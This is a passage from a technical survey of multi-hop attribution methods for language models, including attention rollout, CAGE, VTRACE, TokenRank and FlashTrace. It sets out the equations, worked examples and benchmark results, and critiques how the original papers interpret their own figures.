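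Azarkhalili and Libbrecht also compute the flow differently. Their method finds one flow to all the tokens at once and scores each token by the amount that reaches it. Many different flows can have the same maximum total. For example, if an edge with capacity 0.5 leads to a node that can pass up to 0.4 to each of two tokens, the tokens could receive 0.4 and 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4, or any split in between. To get a single solution, they add a penalty that grows as the flow on any edge approaches zero or the edge's capacity. In the example, each token then receives about 0.25.

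They prove that the scores are Shapley values, a way of dividing a total fairly among the players in a game. The proof defines the value of a group of tokens as the sum of their flows in the complete solution, so a fair division just gives each token its own flow. The proof doesn't show what the model would do if some of the tokens were missing.

In deletion tests on encoder classifiers, the gradients made most of the difference. These are the average falls in the probability of the predicted class after masking between 10% and 90% of the tokens, highest-scoring first:

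| | Short film reviews (SST-2) | Long film reviews (IMDB) |
|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.322 | 0.354 |
| Flow, attention only | 0.371 | 0.313 |
| Flow, gradient only | 0.412 | 0.491 |
| Flow, attention × gradient | 0.427 | 0.498 |

Flow did worse than rollout on the long reviews with attention alone. The combined version beat the other methods on most of the five datasets, but not on Yelp reviews. Much faster flow algorithms have appeared since 2020, but Azarkhalili and Libbrecht still name running time on long inputs as the main limitation of their method.

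### The drift towards the first token

Abnar and Zuidema warned that both of their methods would favour early tokens in a model with a causal mask, and suggested correcting for how many positions each token can attend to. Rollout favours early tokens because the first position can attend only to itself, so any credit that reaches it stays there. In every layer, some of the credit at each other position moves to the first.

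Let $u_t(i)$ be the share of position $i$'s score that falls on tokens other than the first after $t$ layers, and let $m_t$ be the largest such share at any position. Before the first layer, $m_0 = 1$. The first position always has $u_t(1) = 0$. If every position gives the first one a weight of at least $\varepsilon$ in layer $t+1$, then

$$u_{t+1}(i) = \sum_{k=2}^{i} A_{ik}\, u_t(k) \le (1 - \varepsilon)\, m_t$$

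This holds for every $i$, so $m_{t+1} \le (1-\varepsilon)\, m_t$ and therefore $m_t \le (1-\varepsilon)^t$. The total share left for all other tokens shrinks towards zero as layers accumulate, whatever the input text.

Rollout's residual term only slows this down. It halves the weight on the first token, so the limit becomes $(1-\varepsilon/2)^t$. If every position gives the first token 5% of its attention, at most 40% of the credit can remain on the other tokens after 36 layers. If the first token is an attention sink that gets half the attention, at most 0.003% can remain. In a chat model, the first token is often a formatting marker, and rollout would then assign that marker nearly all the credit.

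*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves a sharper version for networks made only of attention layers. It bounds the $j$th token's share by $C(1-(j-1)\varepsilon)^t$, with $C$ below 1, so later tokens lose credit faster. Restricting attention to a window of recent tokens delays the drift but does not prevent it, because credit still moves back one window at a time.

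Many models also have a built-in preference for nearby tokens, which works against the drift. One common version lowers the match score by $m$ for every token of distance. Wu and colleagues show that the score after $t$ layers is then roughly proportional to

$$\binom{t+x}{x} e^{-mx}$$

for a token $x$ positions back. The first factor counts the paths, which multiply with distance, and the second is the penalty for distance. The peak lies about $t/(e^m - 1)$ positions back. For $m = 0.8$, it moves from 10 positions back with 12 layers to 29 with 36 layers. The most highly scored distance thus depends partly on the number of layers.

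Early tokens may really be this influential, in which case the drift would not be a fault in the score. Wu and colleagues found that small attention-only networks favoured early items more as layers were added, even though the training data favoured no position. Large language models behave differently. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (*A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, 2026) used gradients to measure the average influence of each position in ten models with 28 to 80 layers, on three collections of text. The influence was usually U-shaped, with more at the beginning and end than in the middle, and did not collapse onto the first token.

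They then compared this profile with three versions of rollout. They measured error as the average distance the credit would have to move to match the measured profile, as a fraction of the text's length. For texts of 256 tokens, the error was 0.62 without a residual term and 0.60 with the usual half-and-half mix. It fell to 0.09 when they estimated the residual's share in each layer from the sizes of the vectors. Blanking out tokens instead of using gradients gave almost the same results. For texts of 2,048 tokens, the half-and-half mix did nearly as well as the estimated mix in a 30-layer model (0.15 against 0.14), but much worse in a 64-layer model (0.74 against 0.06).

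Herasimchyk and colleagues also worked out when the drift moves all credit to the first token in the limit of infinitely many layers. Under assumptions similar to those of Wu and colleagues, this happens if attention's share of each layer, summed over the layers, grows without limit, as it does for any fixed share, including one half. If the sum stays finite, later tokens keep some credit.

These comparisons isolate the residual term because all three versions used the same attention matrices. The matrices contained only the effect of position for half of the models and a contribution score similar to ALTI's for the other half, rather than raw attention. The profiles were also averages over many texts, so a method could match them perfectly and still pick the wrong sentence in a particular prompt.

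### Hops through depth and hops through text

Even without the drift, rollout would miss much of what happens in a reasoning trace. Like AttnLRP, it treats the "36" in S1 of the egg example as an ordinary input. The model chose "36" because of the final hidden state at the position just before it, but the graph has no edge between that hidden state and the token. A rollout from the answer can therefore credit P for information that arrived through the hidden states at S1 and S2, but not for the model writing 36 rather than 30 in S1.

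ALTI, IFR and Generalized Attention Flow improve the edges inside this graph, but the link is still missing. The number of hops depends on the depth of the model, not on the length of the reasoning.

One way around this is to run rollout again from the position that produced "36" and multiply the resulting scores by the credit that "36" received from the answer. Repeating this for every generated token propagates credit over the text itself.

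## Adding up every path between tokens

Walker and Ewetz propagate credit over the text in this way with a method named CAGE (Context Attribution via Graph Explanations). CAGE doesn't need rollout. It can start from any base method, meaning any way of scoring how much earlier text contributed to one prediction. In their tests it works with whole sentences and builds a graph in three steps:

1. For each generated sentence, score every earlier sentence with the base method, whether it comes from the prompt or from the model.
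2. Set negative scores to zero.
3. Divide the scores for each generated sentence by their sum, so that they add up to 1.

If $T_{ij}$ is the raw score of sentence $j$ for sentence $i$, the weight of the edge between them is

$$\mathbf{A}_{ij} = \frac{\max(T_{ij}, 0)}{\sum_k \max(T_{ik}, 0)}$$

Earlier methods for explaining generated text kept only the scores of the prompt sentences. In the egg example, this leaves P and Q tied at 0.05.

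Walker and Ewetz tried five base methods. The simplest, perturbation, replaces a sentence with end-of-sequence tokens and records how far the log-probability of a later sentence falls. Another, Attn × IG, multiplies attention by integrated gradients, which combine gradients from 20 points between a blank input and the real one. Attn × IG scores tokens, so CAGE averages the scores over all pairs of tokens in the two sentences. This favours short sentences, because one important word in a 4-token sentence raises the average five times as much as the same word in a 20-token sentence.

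Walker and Ewetz call the result an attribution graph. Anthropic's researchers use the same name on their Transformer Circuits Thread for graphs whose nodes are features inside the network.

### The closed form

Multiplying the matrix $\mathbf{A}$ by itself gives the total weight of all two-hop paths between each pair of sentences. Multiplying again gives the three-hop paths, and so on. For the egg example, these are the rows for the answer:

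| | P | Q | S1 | S2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hop ($\mathbf{A}$) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Two hops ($\mathbf{A}^2$) | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.56 | 0 |
| Three hops ($\mathbf{A}^3$) | 0.504 | 0.056 | 0 | 0 |
| Four hops ($\mathbf{A}^4$) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Sum** | **0.804** | **0.196** | **0.76** | **0.7** |

The series has to end. A sentence can receive influence only from earlier sentences, so $\mathbf{A}$ is strictly lower triangular, with zeros on and above the diagonal. Every hop goes back at least one sentence, and a text of $n$ sentences has no path longer than $n-1$ hops. CAGE can therefore compute the whole sum at once:

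$$\mathbf{Y} = \mathbf{A} + \mathbf{A}^2 + \dots + \mathbf{A}^{n-1} = \mathbf{A}(\mathbf{I} - \mathbf{A})^{-1}$$

To check this, multiply the sum by $\mathbf{I} - \mathbf{A}$. Everything cancels except $\mathbf{A} - \mathbf{A}^n$, and $\mathbf{A}^n$ is zero.

The prompt's scores for each generated sentence add up to 1. The first generated sentence can depend only on the prompt, so all its weight goes there. Suppose the second puts 0.3 of its weight on the prompt and 0.7 on the first sentence. The 0.7 traces back entirely to the prompt, so the total is again 1. The same argument applies to every later sentence. If the output to explain has several sentences, CAGE adds their rows, so the scores for two sentences add up to 2.

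Walker and Ewetz also give a formula for a single row, which adds the answer's direct weights to the products of the two weights along each two-hop path. Applied to the original matrix, the formula counts only paths of one or two hops and gives 0.30 for P and 0.14 for Q. It covers all paths only if the rows for earlier sentences already include indirect influence. When they do, the row for S2 is 0.82 for P and 0.18 for Q, and P's total is 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.82 = 0.804.

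For a single answer, passing credit backwards from the latest sentence to the earliest gives the same result without inverting a matrix, and it processes each edge only once, however many paths run through it. S2 holds 0.7 and passes 0.56 of it to S1 and 0.07 to each premise. S1 now holds 0.76 and passes 0.684 to P and 0.076 to Q.

High scores can be hard to interpret. In one of Walker and Ewetz's examples, the prompt contains five facts and the model lists the second, third and fifth. For the last two sentences of the list, CAGE credits the second fact as well as the third and fifth. Walker and Ewetz take this as a sign that the model keeps track of what it has already listed. That may be right, but CAGE would also credit the second fact if the later sentences drew on the first item for any other reason, such as copying its format.

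### What happens without the normalisation

Raw perturbation scores can be much larger than 1. If every edge has a score of 6, a direct link counts 6 and a three-hop path counts 216, so longer paths dominate the total. Negative scores are also a problem because the product of two negative edges is positive. A sentence that made S1 less likely would get positive credit for the answer if S1 also made the answer less likely. Walker and Ewetz show examples of both effects, in which a generated sentence outside the output under study ended up with nearly all the visible credit.

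Their ablation, a test that removes parts of a method to see what they contribute, used 100 questions from MorehopQA, a benchmark that requires combining several facts. These are the deletion MAS scores for two sizes of the model Qwen 3, where lower is better:

| Base method and model | Direct scores | CAGE | Rows not normalised | Negatives also kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation, 8B | 0.360 | 0.250 | 0.325 | 0.332 |
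| Perturbation, 14B | 0.253 | 0.179 | 0.205 | 0.254 |
| Attn × IG, 8B | 0.464 | 0.444 | 0.441 | 0.451 |
| Attn × IG, 14B | 0.438 | 0.433 | 0.433 | 0.433 |

Normalisation clearly helps with perturbation. On the 14B model, the RISE score without it was slightly worse than for direct scores, at 0.183 against 0.179. It makes little difference with Attn × IG, where the 8B model did marginally better without it on both metrics. Walker and Ewetz write that dropping either constraint "consistently degrades performance", but their figures for Attn × IG don't support this. They also didn't test negative scores with normalised rows, so the ablation doesn't isolate the effect of setting negatives to zero.

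When negative scores are set to zero, a prompt sentence that made the model's output less likely gets the same direct score as one the model ignored. Walker and Ewetz accept this to keep the sums stable, and they describe CAGE as an abstraction for tracing influence rather than a description of the model's internal computation.

### VTRACE: edges from value vectors

VTRACE, the method that found the officer's cap, works with single tokens and computes its own edges. Yuan and colleagues start from the update $\Delta_j$, the vector that attention adds to the residual stream of the receiving token $j$ in one layer. This update is a sum of contributions from earlier tokens. The weight of the edge from token $i$ measures how far its contribution points in the same direction as the whole update:

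$$W_{ij} = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \frac{\max\!\big(0,\ \sum_h a_{ji}^{h}\, \langle \tilde f_i^{\,h}, \Delta_j \rangle\big)}{\|\Delta_j\|_2}$$

Here $a_{ji}^h$ is the attention weight in head $h$, $\tilde f_i^{\,h}$ is the value vector of token $i$ after the output matrix and a correction are applied, and the angle brackets stand for the dot product. The outer sum averages over the $L$ layers.

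The three vectors from the ALTI example, (5, 1), (−3, 1) and (2, 0), add up to (4, 2). Their dot products with this sum are 22, −10 and 8. Without the correction, VTRACE would give them weights in the ratio 22 : 0 : 8, or 73%, zero and 27%, while ALTI gave two thirds, zero and one third. Both methods give zero weight to a vector that points against the sum.

VTRACE's correction subtracts the mean vector of all image tokens in the same head from each image token's vector, and the mean of all prompt words from each prompt word's vector. This removes what tokens of the same kind have in common and leaves what is particular to each. Tokens that the model generated keep their full vectors.

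### Discounting long paths

VTRACE adds up the paths with a Katz sum. The name comes from Leo Katz, who published a way of measuring people's status in a group in 1953. Each hop multiplies a path's weight by a factor $\gamma$:

$$R = \gamma W + \gamma^2 W^2 + \gamma^3 W^3 + \dots = (I - \gamma W)^{-1} - I$$

With $\gamma = 1$, this is the same sum as in CAGE. With $\gamma = 0.5$, a direct link counts half, a two-hop path a quarter and a three-hop path an eighth. In the egg example, P gets 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.25 + 0.125 × 0.504, or about 0.151.

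| | P | Q | P's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct links only | 0.05 | 0.05 | 50% |
| All paths, γ = 0.5 | 0.151 | 0.055 | 73% |
| All paths, γ = 1 | 0.804 | 0.196 | 80% |

The discount reduces P's lead because most of P's influence came over the longest path. It also makes the result depend on how much text each node contains. P's path through S1 and S2 has three hops when each sentence is one node, but it might have thirty in a graph of tokens. With $\gamma = 0.5$, thirty hops reduce a path's weight by a factor of about a billion.

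Yuan and colleagues use $\gamma = 1$ by default, and VTRACE performed best at that value in their sensitivity tests. When they applied the same sum to edges from IFR, the best value was around 0.5, so the right discount depends on which method supplies the edges.

One reason is that VTRACE also rescales the edges before summing. It divides the whole matrix by its largest entry, so the strongest edge has a weight of 1. In the egg example, the largest weight is 0.9, so dividing by it raises a one-hop path by 11% and a three-hop path by 37%, and P's score with $\gamma = 1$ becomes 1.06. The effective discount on the original weights is $\gamma$ divided by the largest entry, which differs from one trace to the next. A single unusually strong edge anywhere in the text makes all long paths count for less.

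The weights that a token receives also don't have to add up to 1. If they added up to 0.5 for every token, the total credit would halve with each further hop, and if they added up to 2, it would double for as long as there were earlier tokens to pass it to. CAGE prevents both by normalising the rows.

Yuan and colleagues measured what longer paths add in practice. With direct edges only, 22% of a generated token's credit fell on the token just before it and 58% on the 20 tokens before it. With all paths, the token just before kept 5%, and 75% of the credit went back more than 20 positions. The image's share of the credit for the answer rose more gradually:

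| Paths counted | Image's share |
|---|---|
| One hop | 0.7% |
| Up to two hops | 1.6% |
| Up to eight hops | 6.2% |
| All paths | 8.5% |

Stopping after eight hops would miss about a quarter of the final share. Yuan and colleagues found that deletion and insertion scores improved along with the image's share, although a larger share alone doesn't prove that an explanation is better.

### Scoring tokens in the middle of a path

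A matrix of pairs doesn't yet give one score per token. CAGE reads the answer's row and keeps the entries for the prompt. VTRACE combines two sums for each token $r$. $\text{In}(r)$ adds up the credit that reaches $r$ from all earlier tokens, and $\text{Out}(r)$ adds up the credit that passes from $r$ to the output. The score is

$$u_r = (1 + \text{In}(r)) \times \text{Out}(r)$$

The 1 stands for paths that begin at $r$, and $\text{In}(r)$ for paths that pass through it. In the egg example with $\gamma = 1$ and no rescaling, S2 has an Out of 0.7 and an In of 1.8 (0.82 from P, 0.18 from Q and 0.8 from S1), so its score is 2.8 × 0.7 = 1.96. S1 gets 2 × 0.76 = 1.52, while P and Q stay at 0.804 and 0.196 because nothing comes before them.

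This helps find the steps where several lines of reasoning meet, and Yuan and colleagues used these scores to weight tokens in training. But it favours later tokens, which have more text before them. This bias also affects the ranking of prompt tokens, because VTRACE includes edges between them. A word at the end of a question can receive credit from the words before it and rank higher than its own contribution to the answer justifies. CAGE avoids this by giving prompt sentences no incoming edges.

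VTRACE's last stage puts image and text tokens on a common scale. It masks the image alone, the prompt text alone and then both, and measures how far the log-probability of the response falls each time. Suppose the falls are 2, 5 and 9. The fall from masking both is 2 more than the separate falls combined, and VTRACE splits this extra 2 equally between image and text (the Shapley value for two players). The image's contribution is then 3 and the text's is 6, so VTRACE rescales the image scores to make their total half that of the text scores. This doesn't change the ranking of the patches within the image or the words within the text. If either contribution is zero or negative, VTRACE skips this stage.

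### Attention as a Markov chain

The weights in each row of an attention matrix are positive and add up to 1, so we can read them as probabilities. Imagine a walker who moves from one token to another with a probability equal to the attention weight. A process like this, in which the next move depends only on the current position, is a Markov chain. In *Attention (as Discrete-Time Markov) Chains*, Erel, Dünkel and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to image models. One move from a token gives its ordinary attention row, and two moves give its two-hop attention. If the walker continues for long enough, the probabilities of being at each token usually settle at fixed values, called the steady state. Erel and colleagues call this steady state TokenRank and use it to measure each token's overall importance.

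The name refers to PageRank, Google's method of ranking web pages, in which a page is important if important pages link to it. As in PageRank, the walker has a small probability of jumping to a random token at each move, which guarantees exactly one steady state.

In an image model, all patches can attend to each other, and patches of the same object tend to do so strongly. This keeps the walker inside the object for a while and makes the object's outline clearer. Erel and colleagues tested this by using the attention between a word and the image patches to outline the object that the word names. Average precision rose from 87.2 with one move to 94.3 with two. It fell to 89.8 with three, which they attribute to a drift towards the background. In a masking test on image classifiers, hiding the patches with the highest TokenRank first reduced accuracy faster than hiding those that received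 the most total attention first. However, for three of the four model families, TokenRank's lead over the best alternative was only 0.01 in the area under the curve.

In a language model, the steady state is useless because the causal mask makes the walker end up at the first token whatever the text. Rollout drifts to the first token in the same way.

With the invented weights for "Ann owns two dogs", this happens quickly. A walker who starts at "dogs" has a 0.30 probability of being at "Ann" after one move, 0.50 after two and 0.96 after five. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) describes the first token as the centre node of the graph, with paths leading from it to every other token.

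Random jumps make the steady state less extreme but not much more informative, because the ranking just follows the order of the words. If the walker has a 15% chance of jumping to a random token at each move, "Ann" still gets 79%, followed by "owns" with 9%, "two" with 7% and "dogs" with 4%.

Erel and colleagues give more weight to heads whose matrices have a large second eigenvalue, which measures how slowly the walk settles. This weighting also stops working under a causal mask. The mask makes each matrix triangular, so its eigenvalues are its diagonal entries, and the second-largest is the largest weight that any token after the first gives to itself.

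### Restarting or stopping the walk

The walk becomes more useful for language models if it keeps returning to the place of interest. With probability $1-\alpha$, the walker jumps back to a starting point, which a row vector $u$ specifies. The steady state is then

$$\pi = (1-\alpha)\,u\,(I - \alpha A)^{-1} = (1-\alpha)\,(u + \alpha uA + \alpha^2 uA^2 + \dots)$$

If every restart is at the answer, this is a Katz sum with $\gamma = \alpha$, apart from the constant factor and the term for the starting point. Discounting long paths therefore has the same effect as restarting with some probability.

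Kim and Park (2026), in *Global Importance Estimation for KV Cache Eviction*, use such restarts to decide which tokens a language model can drop from its key-value cache to save memory. They set $\alpha$ to 0.85 and make restarts more likely at recent tokens. They always keep four attention-sink tokens in the cache, so those four can't push other tokens out when the drift towards the start of the text raises their scores. They also multiply each score by the length of the token's value vector. A few rounds of multiplication were enough to bring the ranking very close to the final one.

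In a test on essays with Llama-3.1-8B, Kim and Park compared this kind of propagation with direct attention from the same position. Propagation better predicted which tokens later text would attend to, and dropping the tokens it didn't select changed the model's output less. This shows that indirect links carry some information about what the model will use, but not that the scores explain any particular answer.

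One of the two versions works around the causal mask by linking two tokens whenever the same recent tokens attend to both. These links go both ways, so importance can also move forward in the text. But without restarts, the walk's steady state is proportional to the total attention each token receives from those recent tokens, so running the propagation to convergence would bring back the one-hop score it was meant to improve on.

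The walker can also stop when it reaches certain tokens. In CAGE, it starts at the answer, moves backwards according to the probabilities in $\mathbf{A}$, and stops at the first prompt sentence it reaches. In the egg example, it stops at P with probability 0.804 and at Q with probability 0.196. The 0.76 for S1 is the probability that the walker passes through S1. This interpretation requires normalised rows, because otherwise the weights aren't probabilities.

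Wu, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *Maintaining Informative Coherence*, run the walk forward instead, from the first token to the last, and use the same kind of matrix inverse to calculate how often it visits each token. They treat tokens that the walk seldom reaches as carrying new information. If little of that information reaches the last token, their method adjusts the next-word probabilities to restore it. They designed the method to reduce made-up answers rather than to explain them.

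### How the three methods compare

| | CAGE | VTRACE | TokenRank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes | Sentences | Tokens | Tokens, in one attention matrix |
| Normalisation | Weights into each generated sentence add up to 1 | Largest weight in the matrix is 1 | Softmax weights add up to 1 |
| Discount per hop | None | γ, by default 1 | None, or α with random jumps |
| Main cost | Base method | Storing all pairs of tokens | Repeated multiplication |

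The three also differ in what a hop is. In CAGE and VTRACE, each hop leads to an earlier piece of text that the model took as input when it wrote the later one. TokenRank instead applies the same attention matrix at every hop, although the model uses that matrix only once and computes a new one in the next layer.

With CAGE, adding up the paths takes little compute because even a long trace has only a few hundred or a few thousand sentences. Most of the compute goes into calculating the edges. Perturbation takes about one model run per removed sentence, since a single run gives the new probabilities of all later sentences. Integrated gradients takes 20 gradient calculations per generated token, or 10,000 for a trace of 500 tokens.

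VTRACE gets all its edges from one run of the model, plus three more for the image-text scaling. Once it has the matrix, it can explain any part of the output. Explaining every generated token instead of one selected part raised the median time from 0.24 to 0.26 seconds. At about 3,000 tokens, VTRACE used 31 GB of memory, compared with 87 GB for AttnLRP. But the matrix grows with the square of the sequence length. It has 9 million entries for 3,000 tokens and would have 10 billion for 100,000 tokens. At four bytes each, those 10 billion entries would take up 40 GB before the inversion begins.

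## Tracing back from the answer a few hops at a time

CAGE and VTRACE compute the links between all the pieces of a text, even when the user wants to explain only the answer. FlashTrace, which Pan and colleagues developed in response to their pilot study, avoids most of this work by starting at the answer. It scores everything before the answer, then uses the scores on the reasoning tokens to decide what to trace next. The user chooses how many times to repeat this.

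### Scoring many tokens at once

In one attention head, an earlier token $j$ adds the vector $a_{ij} f_j$ to the state of a later token $i$, where $a_{ij}$ is the attention weight and $f_j$ is $j$'s value vector multiplied by the output matrix. FlashTrace scores this contribution with ALTI's closeness measure, $\max(0,\ \|y_i\|_1 - \|y_i - a_{ij} f_j\|_1)$, where $y_i$ is token $i$'s state after the attention layer. The score is how much the L1 norm of $y_i$ would shrink if the contribution were removed, or zero if it would not shrink.

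FlashTrace also scores what the residual connection carried over from the layer below. It divides the tokens' scores in each layer by a total that includes this residual score, so layers where attention had little effect add little to the final scores. It then sums the results over heads and layers to give each earlier token a single score.

To explain several tokens together, IFR has to run once for each of them and average the results. FlashTrace instead adds the receivers' states and treats the sum as one receiver. If $w_i$ is the weight of target token $i$ (1 for every token of the answer), the combined target and the combined contribution of token $j$ are

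$$Y = \sum_i w_i\, y_i, \qquad Z_j = \sum_i w_i\, a_{ij}\, f_j = f_j \sum_i w_i\, a_{ij}$$

The vector $f_j$ can move outside the sum because it is the same for every receiving token. Suppose a prompt token has weights of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.03 for the three tokens of an answer. FlashTrace adds these to get 0.10, multiplies $f_j$ by 0.10 and compares the result with $Y$ once. Working token by token would take three multiplications and three comparisons.

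For $M$ target tokens, $N$ tokens of text and vectors of $D$ numbers, Pan and colleagues estimate that each layer takes $M \cdot N \cdot D$ operations with the token-by-token method and $N \cdot (M + D)$ with FlashTrace. With $M$ = 5,000 and $D$ = 4,096, FlashTrace needs about 2,250 times fewer operations. They describe its work as linear in the length of the text, because adding up attention weights takes little work compared with the vector arithmetic. This stops being true for very long targets. At 100,000 target tokens, the additions would outnumber the vector operations by 24 to 1, and the total work would grow roughly with the square of the length.

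Adding the states together can also hide a source's contribution. Suppose two target tokens have the states (3, 1) and (−3, 1), and a source adds (1, 0) to each. Scored separately, the source gets 1 for the first token and 0 for the second. But the states add up to (0, 2) and the contributions to (2, 0). Without the source, the sum would be (−2, 2), which is longer, so the source scores 0 for the pair. Pan and colleagues mention this risk but saw no sign that it harmed their results. Explaining only the last token of the response was much worse than explaining the whole span, and raised deletion RISE from 0.033 to 0.214 on long-text questions from HotpotQA.

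### The recursion

The scores from each hop become the weights for the next one:

1. Hop 0 explains the answer. Its scores, $w^{(0)}$, cover both the prompt and the reasoning trace. The share that falls on the trace is $\rho_0$.
2. Hop 1 explains the trace, with each reasoning token weighted by its score from hop 0. This gives new scores $w^{(1)}$ and a new trace share $\rho_1$.
3. Each further hop explains the trace again, using the latest scores as weights.

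FlashTrace then adds up the prompt's scores, which carry the subscript $I$ for input:

$$w_{\text{final}} = w_I^{(0)} + \rho_0\, w_I^{(1)} + \rho_0\, \rho_1\, w_I^{(2)} + \dots$$

The factors in front are the credit remaining in the trace at the start of each hop. Without them, every hop would distribute a full unit of credit again.

In the egg example, with plain attention weights as the edges, hop 0 gives 0.05 to P, 0.05 to Q, 0.2 to S1 and 0.7 to S2, so $\rho_0$ is 0.9. Hop 1 combines the rows for S1 and S2 using the weights 0.2 and 0.7, then rescales the result to add up to 1, which gives 0.278 for P, 0.1 for Q and 0.622 for S1. Multiplying by $\rho_0$ adds 0.25 to P and 0.09 to Q, and leaves 0.56 on S1. Hop 2 splits that 0.56 between P and Q in the ratio 9 to 1.

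| | P | Q | Credit still in the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| After hop 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| After one recursive hop | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.56 |
| After two recursive hops | 0.804 | 0.196 | 0 |

One recursive hop therefore covers all paths of up to two edges, and two cover all paths of up to three. The final totals are the same as CAGE's. They would differ somewhat with FlashTrace's own edge score, because scoring a sum of vectors is not equivalent to scoring each vector and adding the results.

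FlashTrace saves work partly by not tracking paths. Hop 1 shows that P gained 0.25, but not that 0.18 came through S1 and 0.07 through S2. Someone looking for the step where an error entered would need the full matrix or a separate run for each step.

### Time and memory

Pan and colleagues report that FlashTrace was over 130 times faster than IFR, the most efficient of the other methods, on a target of 5,000 tokens. FlashTrace took under 20 seconds, while IFR took over 38 minutes. The prompt in this test was only 100 tokens long, and the machine had five GPUs with 400 GB of memory in total.

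FlashTrace's speed-up over IFR depends on the length of the target, because IFR's running time grows with each target token. On HotpotQA questions with 4,096 tokens of text, FlashTrace took 9.1 seconds and IFR took 12.7. The gap was probably this small because the answers were short. AttnLRP was faster than both, at 2.6 seconds.

Memory can be a bigger obstacle than time. The basic version of FlashTrace stores the attention weights of every head in every layer. For a model with 36 layers and 32 heads, a 10,000-token text produces 115 billion weights, which take up 230 GB at two bytes each. However, FlashTrace goes through the layers in the same order as the model, so it can recompute each layer's weights when it needs them and then discard them. With Qwen-3 4B and 2,048 tokens, this cut peak memory from 35.4 to 13.4 GiB and raised the running time from 2.0 to 2.8 seconds.

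### How many hops are enough

Pan and colleagues use one recursive hop in all their main experiments. They compared different numbers of hops on MorehopQA, using deletion scores, where lower is better:

| Recursive hops | RISE | MAS |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.127 | 0.209 |
| 1 | 0.128 | 0.205 |
| 2 | 0.130 | 0.206 |
| 3 | 0.133 | 0.209 |

In the table, RISE was best with no recursion, and one hop improved MAS by only 2%. These results don't support the claim in Pan and colleagues' conference abstract that a single recursive hop "substantially improves faithfulness". Most of FlashTrace's lead over other methods on this dataset must therefore come from scoring whole spans, not from the recursion.

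The recursion moved credit from the trace to the prompt, as intended. But these metrics depend only on how credit is divided within the prompt, so moving more credit there doesn't change the scores if the proportions stay the same. The deletion test also measured the probability of the whole response, including the trace. Many reasoning tokens probably depend on the prompt directly, so a method can score well on this test without tracing how a premise reached the answer.

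A comparison with a slower method suggests that FlashTrace does lose some accuracy. Exhaustive token-level propagation runs IFR separately for every reasoning token and follows the links through the whole trace. On 100 MorehopQA questions, it compared with one-hop FlashTrace as follows:

| | RISE | MAS | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive propagation | 0.116 | 0.193 | 11.2 s |
| FlashTrace | 0.128 | 0.205 | 0.72 s |

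Pan and colleagues say that FlashTrace matches the exhaustive method, although FlashTrace's scores are 10% and 6% worse. The exhaustive method follows more hops and scores each token separately. The separate scoring is the more likely reason for its advantage, because extra hops alone made FlashTrace's RISE slightly worse. Eleven seconds is not a long wait for someone checking a single important answer.

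In their failure analysis, Pan and colleagues also link FlashTrace's errors to the summing of tokens. FlashTrace works best when the evidence is concentrated in a few tokens, such as the names in a HotpotQA question. When many tokens each contribute a little, it spreads credit thinly, and important tokens can drop out of the top of the ranking. Formatting marks and connecting words can also get more credit than their meaning justifies. Pan and colleagues advise treating the scores as a rough guide in such cases and using exhaustive propagation when fine detail matters.

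### Many weak paths

Yuan and colleagues object that methods with a limited number of hops miss evidence that travels along many weak paths. FlashTrace includes every reasoning token at each hop, however low its score, so after one recursive hop it has counted all the two-edge paths, including weak ones, but not the longer paths. The officer's cap example doesn't quite support the objection to FlashTrace, because it compares counting all paths in VTRACE, which ranked the cap much higher, with following only the strongest one.

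Longer paths can matter a great deal. In VTRACE's measurements, stopping at paths of two edges would miss about four fifths of the credit due to the image. When Yuan and colleagues removed multi-hop propagation from VTRACE, deletion RISE for images and text together worsened from 0.187 to 0.273, a far larger change than any in FlashTrace's hop test.

Some of this difference may have little to do with the length of the reasoning. VTRACE also includes links between prompt tokens, and the question comes after the image, so credit can pass from the response to a word in the question and then to the image without going through any other reasoning step. FlashTrace's hops go only through the reasoning trace. The choice of edges matters too. When the edges came from IFR, whose edges are similar to FlashTrace's, the multi-hop sum worked best with long paths heavily discounted.

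*Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) provides evidence on hop counts from another setting, conversations in which an AI agent calls tools such as a booking database. The method traces a claim back through earlier turns, where a turn is one message or tool result. It scores all earlier turns with any base method, keeps the top three, and repeats this for each one until it reaches messages from the user or system. A tool result contains no text from the model, so the method links it directly to the turn that called the tool.

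In one conversation, an airline's agent tells a customer that travel insurance will provide a full refund. Direct attribution points to the preceding tool result, which confirms the cancellation but contains nothing about insurance. Repeated tracing leads to the turn where the agent decided the customer was eligible, then to the customer's health reason and, through a database lookup, to the user ID the customer gave at the start.

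Tang and colleagues varied the maximum number of hops on two sets of such conversations and compared the links they found with reference graphs. The set with deeper dependencies needed more hops. Accuracy levelled off at about four hops on ConFETTI, where the longest path in a reference graph averaged 3.6 hops, and at about eight on TauBench, where it averaged 6.9.

This result is partly built into the measure, because a method that stops after four hops can't find a link at the sixth. The deletion test only requires the right prompt tokens to be near the top of the ranking. Language models also wrote the reference graphs, which show where information in the text came from and not necessarily what the attributing model used. Repeated tracing raised the share of original sources found on TauBench from 40% to 77% even for a scorer that only compared the meanings of sentences. Deep dependencies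 in these conversations almost always ran through tool calls, so the results may not carry over to ordinary reasoning.

One recursive hop should be enough when the steps behind the answer drew directly on the prompt, as when a model quotes the relevant passages and then answers. It is less likely to be enough when a model uses a premise early and carries it through a long calculation. FlashTrace's variable-tracking tests all used one recursive hop, and the method recovered 76% of the relevant tokens for chains of four assignments, 66% for six and 51% for ten. The missing hops may explain only part of this decline, because longer chains also have more relevant tokens to fit into the top 10% of the ranking.

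The credit still in the trace limits how much later hops can change the result. If every hop left 90% of its credit in the trace, 81% would remain after one recursive hop and 11% after twenty. If every hop left 30%, only 9% would remain after one recursive hop. No prompt token can gain more than what remains, so once the gap between two tokens is larger than that, further hops cannot reverse their order. In the egg example, P leads Q by 0.16 after one recursive hop, with 0.56 still in the trace, so their order isn't yet certain.

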